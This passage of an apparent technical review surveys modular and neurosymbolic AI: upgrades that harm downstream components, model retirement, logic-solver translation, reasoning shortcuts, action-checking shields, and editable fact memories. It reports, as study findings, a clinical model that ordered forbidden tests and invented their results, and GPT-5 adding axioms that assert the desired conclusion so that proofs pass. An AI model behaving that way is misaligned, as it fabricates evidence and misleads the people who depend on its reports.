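Suppose a component reads the amounts on 100 orders. The old version reads 90 correctly and marks the other ten "unknown", and a clerk then enters those ten correctly. The new version reads 95 correctly and returns a wrong amount for the other five. The component's accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but the share of orders that the whole system handles correctly has fallen from 100% to 95%. Type checking would not detect the problem, because every output has a permitted type in both versions. A statistical contract could detect it by limiting the share of stated amounts that are wrong, but only if somebody had included that limit and labelled orders were available to check it.

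Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured how correcting one component affects a system that writes captions for images. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns them into 500 candidate captions without seeing the image, and a reranker picks one. People can read what passes between these components, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output at a time and ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Other workers then judged the captions for 1,000 images.

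| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: all repairs | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, by 0.7 points. This difference could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the workers removed the word, the caption described a person, because the language model gave a low probability to teddy bears in glasses. The reranker also mattered more than the detector, where the designers had expected repairs to help most. The readable interfaces made it possible to find out where repairs were worthwhile, but they did not keep the effects of a repair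 local. The full set of repairs and evaluations cost $1,850.

Retraining the neighbouring components might seem to solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that it need not. They defined a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a component better at its own task but makes a later component worse, even after engineers retrain the later one. Let $L(w,v)$ be the error of a later model $w$ that uses the output of an earlier model $v$, and let $L^*$ be the lowest possible error. They split the excess error into three parts:

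$$L(w,v)-L^* = \big[L(w^\dagger,v)-L^*\big] + \big[L(w_H^\dagger,v)-L(w^\dagger,v)\big] + \big[L(w,v)-L(w_H^\dagger,v)\big]$$

Here $w^\dagger$ is the best possible model for $v$'s output, and $w_H^\dagger$ is the best that the later model's design allows. The first bracket grows if $v$ loses information that the later task needs. The second grows if the later model is too simple to use $v$'s output, and the third grows if that model has too little training data to learn how. An upgrade to $v$ can reduce its own error and still increase any of the three brackets.

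Wu and colleagues replaced one component of a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and uses those distances to detect cars and pedestrians. The component predicts disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images. The new version reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and a second detector also got worse. The new version was better at close range and worse beyond 20 metres, where most of the cars were.

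One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new estimator, even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the upgrade should have helped. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, for whom the new estimates were noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimator raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, so the detector needed different training to benefit from the upgrade.

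Language models that each perform best on their own task can also combine badly. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, divided the diagnosis of abdominal pain into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory values and naming the disease. They measured eight models on each task, using half of 2,380 patient records, and assembled the best performer for each task into one system. On the other half, this system diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly and did better than only two of the 25 other combinations, the best of which reached 77.4%.

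The diagnosing model had reached 78% in the first round, when it did all three tasks itself. In the combined system, the model that ordered tests stopped too early in 7.1% of cases. In 13.9% of cases, the diagnosing model tried to order further tests, which its instructions did not allow, and made up the results. Strict output formats in the prompts did not prevent this. The rate was 0.4% in the best-performing combination.

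Part of the trouble was how Bedi and colleagues chose the "best" test-ordering model. They used a score that rewards following guidelines with few tests, and across all their systems that score had almost no correlation with correct diagnoses. A typed interface could have rejected any diagnosis that cited a test missing from the patient's record, but it could not have supplied the scan that the first model failed to order.

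### Upgrading the language model

For most companies, the language model changes more often than any other component because the supplier withdraws old versions. Replacing it can cause negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative-flip rates above 60% in the worst cases, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better overall.

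Newer models still have this problem. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions 50 times each, to separate real changes from random variation. Upgrades that improved the overall score did so by up to 7.3 percentage points, but they also made answers to up to 8.3% of the questions reliably worse. Engineers would like to retest only the questions at risk, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that identified them across six updates of open-weight models. The old model's confidence was not enough, and the best predictor depended on the task.

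*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of changing models in Tursio, a product that turns questions into database queries and makes about 33 model calls for each one. Its developers had written the prompts for GPT-4-32k, and with that model they passed every test. The same prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Some of the failures were the kind that a typed interface can catch, such as explanatory messages that the next program couldn't parse, or column names that didn't exist in the database. Others were valid queries with the wrong meaning, such as queries without the sorting that "over time" implies. Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. A small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found comparable changes between versions of Claude, including JavaScript where the prompt required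 Python.

Replacement can also go well. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, replaced the model in a customer-support product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The product requires answers in a fixed XML format, with a flag for questions the model cannot answer. Two candidates failed to follow the format consistently. A third, Qwen3-32B, followed it consistently once the prompt included examples, and it became the main replacement. On the company's own test set, its estimated accuracy was 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, and the old prompt worked well with it.

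Casey and colleagues provide the best evidence here for replacing a model behind a stable interface. Besides checking the output format, they compared the models' correctness, refusals to answer, style and speed. Several models that produced valid XML failed these tests. The interface made the replacement simpler, but confidence in the new model still came from testing the whole product.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines changes to open-source applications after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew models. Only about 3% of the projects already had an abstraction layer, a common interface to different models. Of the migrations, 94% required changes to source code because developers had written the model's name there. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, although not all of those applications had visibly broken. Kim concludes that an abstraction layer makes the fix smaller,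 but migrations added a median of 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without one. Projects with a layer may have been more complex to begin with. They were also almost as likely to migrate late, at 70% compared with 72%.

### Whether coding agents vindicate the approach

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the field had already accepted the case for combining neural networks with symbols. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. He pointed to a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested conditions, which he called "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

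The label is reasonable under a broad definition. Chiatti and colleagues also count language models that use tools as neurosymbolic. But an agent can contain symbolic code without succeeding because of it, and Marcus reports no comparison with the code removed or the model changed.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares the effects of replacing a coding agent's model and replacing its harness, the program that supplies the model's prompts and tools and runs its actions. On a set of hard coding tasks, running the same agent again changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. This suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, but every agent had a harness, so the comparison does not show how well a model would do without one. However, *When Agents Fail* (2026) found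 that changing the harness can reverse which model ranks higher on a benchmark.

Adding components can also reduce performance. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested every combination of five add-ons to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions that require several facts. Tool use alone averaged 0.233, and all five add-ons together scored 0.177. Larger models may work better with the added components.

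Marcus himself writes that the symbolic part of Claude Code "is a mess" and calls for major advances in software engineering, which weakens the case that symbols will make maintenance easier. Anyone can read an approval rule written as an if-statement, but if it sits under 12 levels of conditions, an engineer has to understand all of them to know when it applies. Even when code is explicit, only good boundaries between components limit the effects of changing it.

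Coding agents often lack such boundaries between the program and the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that the program and the model depend on each other. Codex, OpenAI's agent, has separate prompts and tool settings for different models. OpenCode, which works with models from several suppliers, uses one file-editing format for GPT models and another for most others. A company that replaces the model in such an agent may therefore have to change the program too. A supplier that makes both can update them together on release day, but a company that buys its model from someone else has to update its program afterwards.

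## Passing reasoning and rules to a logic program

A logic program contains only facts and rules, so a rule doesn't get buried in nested conditions. A separate, general-purpose program called a solver works out what follows from the facts and rules, so an engineer can change a company's approval policy by editing one rule, without changing the solver.

A solver accepts only symbols, so another component must produce them from an employee's message or a scanned form. In one common design, a language model translates a question into logic and the solver computes the answer. In another, a neural network learns to produce the symbols by training through the logic program. The solver follows its rules exactly in both designs, so many of the errors occur in converting text or images to symbols.

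### From a sentence to a formula to an answer

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) developed the translating design at about the same time. Logic-LM uses one of four kinds of solver, depending on the problem. LINC always uses first-order logic and the theorem prover Prover9.

First-order logic describes things with predicates, such as Book(x) for "x is a book". It joins them with connectives such as ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"), and makes general statements with ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). One of Olausson and colleagues' examples has two premises: when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge, and Harry read the book "Walden". The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. A complete translation of the premises would be

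$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\text{Person}(x)\wedge\text{Reads}(x,y)\wedge\text{Book}(y)\rightarrow\text{Gains}(x,\text{Knowledge})\big)$$

$$\text{Person}(\text{Harry}),\quad \text{Book}(\text{Walden}),\quad \text{Reads}(\text{Harry},\text{Walden})$$

The solver substitutes Harry for $x$ and Walden for $y$, finds all three conditions among the facts, and derives Gains(Harry, Knowledge). The answer is "true". It would be "false" if the solver could derive the opposite, and "uncertain" if it could derive neither.

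The language model's translation included the rule, but its only fact was Reads(Harry, Walden). It left out that Harry is a person, which the text takes for granted, and that "Walden" is a book, which the text states. Prover9 therefore answered "uncertain", which follows from the formulas but is the wrong answer to the question.

Passing the reasoning to a solver helps most when the proof is long and the language is simple. On ProofWriter, a set of artificially generated puzzles, GPT-4 with LINC answered 98.3% of questions correctly, and its accuracy stayed close to that level even for the longest proofs. Without the solver, GPT-4 got worse as the proofs got longer. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural language, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% when it reasoned step by step in words, a difference that could be due to chance.

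The two methods made different mistakes on FOLIO. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for reasoning in words. But it identified 60% of the true and false conclusions, while reasoning in words identified 75%. Olausson and colleagues explain that translations often lose information but rarely add false information, so the solver usually fails by answering "uncertain", and a company could send those cases to a clerk.

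### How often the translation is wrong

Some translations do not run. GPT-4's formulas ran for 79.9% of Pan and colleagues' FOLIO problems, but for 32.6% of problems from a law-school admission test. A small inconsistency can also break a proof without causing an error message. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. A solver treats the two as unrelated predicates.

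Pan and colleagues sent the solver's error messages back to the model so that it could correct its formulas. With this feedback, the share of FOLIO translations that the solver could run rose to 85.8%, but accuracy on those translations went from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can identify problems such as a missing bracket, but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

Suppose that the company's policy reads "Only orders with two approvals may be paid." The correct formula is

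$$\forall x\,\big(\text{MayBePaid}(x)\rightarrow\text{TwoApprovals}(x)\big)$$

If the model reverses the implication, the solver can prove that any order with two approvals may be paid, including one from a supplier that the company has blocked. The one-step proof is valid, but its conclusion is wrong because the policy makes two approvals necessary, not sufficient.

Newer models write formulas that run far more reliably, which makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to solve 303 logic problems in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. When a model wrote the translation and the proof in a single pass, 87% to 99% of its outputs compiled. On FOLIO, when the model was free to choose its answer, about 85% to 87% of the answers that compiled were correct. In one failure, DeepSeek-R1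 translated the relation in "a design by Max" as "Adores", so the formula meant that Max admired the design, not that he made it. The system answered "true" when the correct answer was "false", and a language model judging the translations missed the mistake.

That judge attributed only 29 of 124 wrong answers in the single-pass tests to unfaithful translation. The true number could be higher, since the judge missed the error about Max. Many of the other wrong answers came from ambiguous or faulty problems.

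Kim and colleagues also tried freezing the translation before a second call to the same model wrote the proof. GPT-5 added unsupported axioms during the second call in 107 cases. Of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, 59 stated the desired conclusion as an axiom. An ordinary program can detect added axioms by comparing the two versions of the translation. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the frozen translation, but some of its translations were already wrong, and a comparison cannot find errors that appear in both versions.

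Predicate names are also weaker evidence than they look. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that renaming Cube to P₁ in every formula leaves the logic identical, so the name is only a hint to the reader. The paper also shows that a sentence can have several correct translations. "Every student passed some exam" can become a relation between students and exams, or a single predicate, PassedSomeExam. Both fit the sentence, but only the relation lets a later rule depend on which exam a student passed. This makes translations hard to score. Comparing them with one reference formula penalises correct alternatives, while checking only the final answer accepts wrong formulas that happen to give the right result.

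### Checking the translation itself

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check a translation without asking another language model for a verdict. Their system works in three steps:

1. A hand-written grammar of English finds the possible readings of the sentence, up to a fixed limit.
2. A program turns each reading into a formula.
3. A solver looks for a situation in which the language model's formula and one of these formulas would differ in truth. If no such situation exists, the two are equivalent and the system certifies the translation.

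"Every student read a book" can mean that the students may have read different books or that they all read the same one, and the system accepts a translation that matches either reading. It rejects a translation if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches. If the search is incomplete or inconclusive, it abstains.

Clark and Katz tested three small language models. On three standard sets of puzzles, between 66.1% and 73.6% of the translations matched the reference, but only 23.1% did on a new set of longer sentences. Larger models would probably do better. The language models that judged translations directly were poor at finding errors. On the longer sentences, the best one rejected only half of the formulas the researchers had deliberately altered.

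When the system answered a question only if it had certified every sentence, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker. When it used the first translations that ran, without checking them, it answered 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions correctly, but about 15% of its answers were wrong. Requiring certification lowers coverage because a single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being certified, the system can answer only about 36% of 20-sentence problems.

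The perfect accuracy also depends on the benchmarks' simple, controlled language. For each benchmark, the researchers built conventions linking English to the predicates, and a company would need to do the same for its own vocabulary. Even then, the grammar allows some readings that people would not intend. In five cases, the system certified a sentence of the form "Some A is not P" as meaning that no A is P. An auditor who read the certificate for "Some order is not urgent" could wrongly conclude that no order is urgent.

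### Training a network through a logic program

Instead of relying on a language model that already knows what words mean, an engineer can train a network to supply the symbols that a logic program needs. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, did this with pictures of handwritten digits. Each training example is a pair of pictures labelled only with the sum of the two digits. The program contains one rule:

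```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The predicate `digit` is a neural network that looks at one picture and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Everything else is ordinary arithmetic. If $p_1(i)$ is the probability that the first picture shows $i$, and $p_2(j)$ the probability that the second shows $j$, the probability of a total $s$ is the sum over all pairs that add up to it:

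$$P(s)=\sum_{i+j=s}p_1(i)\,p_2(j)$$

Suppose that the pictures show 3 and 5, so the label is 8. The half-trained network gives the first picture probabilities of 0.6 for 3, 0.3 for 5 and 0.1 for 8. It gives the second 0.5 for 5, 0.4 for 3 and 0.1 for 0. Three pairs contribute to a total of 8:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
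| 8 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The program therefore gives the correct total a probability of 0.43, and the loss is $-\log 0.43$, or about 0.84. To reduce the loss, training has to know how much each of the network's outputs contributed. Given that the total is 8, the first digit is 3 with probability 0.30/0.43, or 0.70. The corresponding figures for 5 and 8 are 0.28 and 0.02. If the network's last layer turns scores into probabilities in the same way as a language model's, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the network's probability minus this revised one:

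$$0.60-0.70=-0.10,\qquad 0.30-0.28=+0.02,\qquad 0.10-0.02=+0.08$$

Training moves each score against its slope, which raises the score for 3 and lowers the other two, even though no label identifies the first picture as a 3. Backpropagation carries these corrections through the network to its weights.

Manhaeve and colleagues' system learned faster and scored higher than a conventional network trained directly on sums. It also helped with maintenance, because the researchers could extend it by changing the program. When they made the program read a list of digits as one number, the system could add three-digit numbers using a digit network trained on single-digit sums. Accuracy was somewhat lower because each extra digit added a chance of error, but the conventional network could not handle the longer numbers at all.

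Marra and colleagues argue that, contrary to a common belief, this kind of training can work even if the symbolic part is not differentiable, that is, even if the trainer cannot calculate slopes through the reasoning itself. In the example, the solver would only need to return the revised probabilities 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, which the trainer could use as soft labels for the first picture to get the same corrections. Other methods find the smallest change that makes the network's symbols consistent with the rules, or estimate a slope by calling the solver several times.

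They also deny that the symbols must be independent. Multiplying $p_1(3)$ by $p_2(5)$ assumes that errors on the two pictures are unrelated, which would be wrong for two approval fields on the same blurred scan. A designer can model the connection by adding a fact, "the scan is blurred", with its own probability, and making both readings depend on it.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

The digit network can be reused only if its output "3" means the digit 3. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies failures of this condition, called reasoning shortcuts. It defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned meanings that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

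In their driving example, a car's network represents pedestrians as red lights. The car's rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", so the mistake still leads to the action in the training label, and training produces no error signal to correct it.

A small calculation shows how little the answers determine. With two yes-or-no concepts, four kinds of scene are possible. A network that always gets the action right must report neither concept when the road is clear. In each of the other three scenes it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, since all of these lead to "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign meanings with a perfect score, and only one of them matches the names. Marconato and colleagues give the general form of this count:

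$$\#\{\alpha:\ \beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every scene } g \text{ in training}\}$$

Here $g$ stands for the true concepts, $\alpha(g)$ for the concepts the network reports and $\beta$ for the action that follows from the rule. More photographs would not reduce the count, because training already includes all four kinds of scene.

Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition with even weaker supervision, in which the network receives three pictures and only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule every time by labelling every picture a zero, since 0 + 0 = 0.

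Marconato and colleagues measured answers and concepts separately, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that drops with both false reports and missed ones. The table shows some of their results for DeepProbLog.

| Task and training | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, only 16 of the 100 pairs | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Same, with concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Same, with concept labels and an entropy penalty | 91.9 | 88.0 |
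| Sums of a few digit pairs | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Sums and products of the same pairs | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving scenes | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving scenes, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the first task, each training pair consisted of two even digits or two odd ones, so the network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. Labelling the concepts directly helped only after Marconato and colleagues added an entropy penalty, which pushes the network to use all its symbols instead of a few. The same remedies had different effects on other training methods, and the researchers found no approach that worked for all of them.

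Extra tasks can be very effective because a wrong meaning must then satisfy several rules at once. In the two-concept driving example, suppose training also includes an ambulance that may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. This reduces the 27 possible assignments to four. The network must now recognise every pedestrian, but it can still misreport the traffic light whenever a pedestrian is present. Those errors would matter if someone wrote a rule about traffic lights alone.

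Designers can also restrict the network's input. When the network processed both digit pictures together, 96.7% of the well-trained DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut, even though training included all 100 digit pairs, but none did when it had to process each picture separately. Separating the inputs is easy when each digit has its own picture, and much harder when a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in one photograph.

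The driving benchmark is the closest of these to a real application. It uses real road scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score by about three points. They helped little with left turns, because many of the human labels for the relevant concepts were wrong.

People can also correct the symbols while the system is in use. Marra and colleagues note that this gives direct feedback on what the symbols mean, provided that users understand the concepts, but they report no measurements. In practice each correction is one more concept label, and somebody has to find the error first. A reviewer who examines only wrong decisions will never find a shortcut that leads to correct ones. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) say in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that nobody has yet found an effective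 remedy that avoids extensive labelling.

### Checking an action before it happens

The company's approval rule doesn't need a network to learn it, because the company can state it exactly. A shield is a program that compares each proposed action with such a formal specification and then accepts, repairs or rejects it. For purchase orders, the specification could be

$$\forall o\,\big(\text{Pay}(o)\wedge\text{amount}(o)>5000\rightarrow\exists a\,\exists b\,(a\neq b\wedge\text{Approved}(a,o)\wedge\text{Approved}(b,o))\big)$$

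where $a$ and $b$ are managers. If the assistant proposes to pay a €7,000 order that only Marie has approved, the shield can reject the payment or replace it with a request to a second manager. Once that manager approves, the shield lets the payment through.

Marra and colleagues distinguish this enforcement from encouraging compliance. A designer could penalise the model during training whenever it breaks the rule, but training would weigh the penalty against other goals, so the model could still break the rule later. A shield can also act while the model is choosing its output. Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that give forbidden outputs a probability of zero. If the assistant assigns 0.7 to paying, 0.2 to asking a second manager and 0.1 to refusing, such a layer removes paying and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33.

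Checking each output is also more practical than proving that the network will always produce correct outputs. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difficulty of such proofs grows exponentially with the network's depth and width, which makes them infeasible for large language models unless engineers drastically simplify the models.

The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and each can fail without any fault in the shield:

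- **Perception.** The facts that reach the shield must be true. If the assistant reads €7,400 on an invoice as €4,700, the payment passes with one approval.
- **Specification.** The formula must capture what the company wants. The one above permits an employee to split a €7,000 purchase into two orders of €3,500.
- **Environment.** The world must behave as the designers assumed. A manager may have lost the authority to approve purchases an hour before the staff list is updated, or the assistant may have another way to start a payment that bypasses the shield.

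When designers can measure a source of error, they can replace the absolute guarantee with a probabilistic one. If the assistant misreads 1% of orders and the other assumptions hold, at most 1% of orders can lead to a payment that breaks the rule. Reasoning shortcuts are particularly bad perception errors here because they may be rare in testing and then occur in every case of a new kind. For example, a proof that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on does not cover pedestrians whom the network reports as red lights.

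Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues for placing several readable checkpoints inside a model's computation so that an auditor can, for example, change a refund amount before the system acts on it. The paper reports no experiment, and Yang acknowledges that experts can write the necessary symbols for a narrow field but not for everything a general-purpose language model covers. Yang illustrates the difficulty with Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand. Purchase approvals are narrow enough for the method to be realistic.

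### The cost of exact inference

Checking one order against the approval rule takes almost no computing time. The time rises when the system must consider every possible reading of uncertain inputs. Two single digits have 100 possible combinations, and two three-digit numbers have a million. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a logical formula is #P-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which no known method does efficiently in every case.

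Some problems have a structure that makes them much easier. When adding two three-digit numbers, a program can work column by column and keep only the probability of a carry. Each column then involves at most 200 combinations (100 pairs of digits, with or without a carry), for a total of at most 600 instead of a million. DeepProbLog looks for such savings by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. It can evaluate the finished circuit quickly relative to its size, but for some formulas the circuit itself becomes exponentially large.

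Marra and colleagues therefore treat the claim that neural-symbolic systems cannot scale as another misconception. Programs can sample some of the combinations, train a second network to estimate the result, or run the calculations in parallel on graphics processors. Some methods keep narrowing a lower and an upper bound on the exact probability and can stop at any time. If a company accepts a 1% risk of a forbidden payment and the bounds have reached 0.2% and 0.6%, the program can stop because the upper bound is already below 1%.

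Their largest example is protein design, where approximate training has handled thousands of interacting amino acids at once. This is good evidence that training can scale, but weaker evidence that certification can, because training can succeed with a rough signal about how to adjust the network, while a certificate needs a bound that holds. When full certification takes too much computation, Marra and colleagues suggest certifying individual components or limiting the guarantee to stated operating conditions. They leave open how guarantees for separate components combine into one for the whole system.

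## Keeping facts in a database the model must consult

A solver that reasons without error from an outdated Antwerp address will still send the driver to the wrong place. The company could keep its addresses in a database and correct them there, but a language model that learned the old address in training may keep giving it.

The usual way to connect a model to outside facts is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. With RAG, everything the model learned in training stays in its weights, so deleting a document doesn't delete the fact from the model, and when a document and the weights disagree, either can determine the answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that keep their facts in an editable store from the start.

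### A memory made of triples

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, attached a "fact memory" to a transformer. The memory holds 1.54 million triples from Wikidata, a public database. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom). The subject and relation together form a key, and all the objects that go with them form its value. The model computes a vector for each key from learned vectors for the subject and the relation.

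To fill the gap in "Charles Darwin was born in ___ in 1809", the network turns the gap into a query vector, finds the key that matches it best, and averages the vectors of that key's objects into one vector, $f$. It then mixes $f$ with $c$, its own prediction from the sentence:

$$q = \lambda c + (1-\lambda) f$$

Here $\lambda$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the memory contains no suitable fact. The answer is the entity whose vector lines up best with $q$.

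An engineer can add a triple to this memory without retraining the model. To test this, Verga and colleagues removed from both the training text and the memory the facts that answered a set of trivia questions. The model then got 38.7% of the questions right. Inserting the missing triples raised this to 48.0%, compared with 56.5% for a model that had the facts from the start. The published version, *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (2021), also reports that the model scored 27 points higher on one test than a model with twenty times as many parameters.

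Changing existing facts worked less well. When the researchers replaced the answers to the test questions with plausible alternatives and altered the memory to match, the model gave the new answer only 30% of the time. They attribute the drop to conflict between the memory and the weights, and the formula shows how the weights can override an edit. Suppose the memory returns Ghent, the network's own prediction is Antwerp, and the two cities' vectors have unit length and are at right angles. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, Antwerp scores 0.6 and Ghent 0.4, so the model still answers Antwerp. Verga and colleagues expected deletion to be harder still and left it for later work.

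### Training a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the competing copy out of the weights. They later changed "large" to "limited", and the models are now called limited memory language models (LMLMs). Building and using one takes three steps.

1. Annotate the training text. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of passages. After some filtering, Llama 3.1 8B learns from this sample and marks the facts in the rest of the text. Each mark is a lookup, with an entity, a relation and a value, and all the lookups together form the database.
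2. Train the model on the annotated text, leaving the returned values out of the loss.
3. Let the model query the database as it writes. When it produces a marker that opens a lookup, it goes on to write an entity and a relation. A separate program finds the closest entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

After the first step, a sentence about Napoleon looks roughly like this:

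```
Napoleon was born on {Napoleon, Birth Date -> August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.
```

The training loss is the usual one with some positions missing:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$V$ contains the positions of the returned values and of the marker that closes each lookup. In the example, the date inside the braces doesn't count towards the loss. The second date does count, but the model can copy it from a few words earlier, so memorising it helps little. The model still has to learn when to make a lookup and what query to write.

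The matching in the third step is approximate. The program converts the query and the database entries into vectors that represent their meaning, and compares them. If the best similarity score is below 0.6, it returns "unknown". Approximate matching lets a query for "Date of Birth" find an entry filed under "Birth Date", but it can also return an entry about something else.

Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 million to 382 million parameters, on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The database has 54.6 million triples. They also trained standard models of the same designs on the same text, without lookups, for comparison. The table shows results for the largest model and for some existing models. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. In T-REx, a model completes a factual sentence, and its answer counts as correct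 if the right word is among the first five words it produces.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382M | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382M | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM, 382M, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Pythia, 1B | 21.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.3 | 67.3 |

The LMLM comes close to Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many parameters. This comparison somewhat favors the LMLM, which trained only on Wikipedia, because the tests ask for Wikipedia-style facts. The standard model is a fairer comparison, and the LMLM's gain over it in FactScore is large. The gain on T-REx is less certain, because the two models scored 34.6 and 34.5 under a stricter rule that accepts only the first word. The lookups did no measurable harm to general language understanding, but both models averaged about 38% on those tests, where guessing would give 31%, so they had little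 ability to lose.

RAG is the more relevant competitor for a company that only wants correct answers. Zhao and colleagues gave a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 the four most relevant Wikipedia passages for each question. This RAG system scored lower than an LMLM of the same size on FactScore (20.1 against 23.9) but higher on T-REx (75.8 against 58.7). They suggest that whole passages cover more of the facts tested in T-REx. The comparison is rough because the RAG system used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had been trained on different text. Still, the results give no reason to prefer an LMLM for accuracy alone. The case for an LMLM depends on whether changing the database actually changes the facts the model states.

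The row with the database off is a first check on whether facts stay out of the weights, and the result is not entirely reassuring. A model with no facts in its weights should do very badly on T-REx without its database, but this one completed 38.5% of the sentences correctly. Some of these will be good guesses. For example, one test sentence reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ___", and "actor" is a reasonable guess for an Indian with a Wikipedia page. But Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights. Training leaves values out of the loss only where the annotating model has marked a fact, so the language model can still learn facts from mentions the annotating model misses.

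### Forgetting invented authors

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, for example because a person has asked a company to delete their data. TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns all 4,000 pairs and must then forget some of them. Testers compare it with a second model that never saw the pairs to be forgotten. The forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models (a p-value above 0.05). The model should also do as well as before on everything else.

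Zhao and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 1B to look facts up in a database, stored the facts about the authors there, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the pairs. The model passed immediately, with no loss elsewhere. Their main comparison, negative preference optimisation, trains a model away from the unwanted answers. This training damaged the model's other knowledge, including what it knew about the authors it was supposed to remember.

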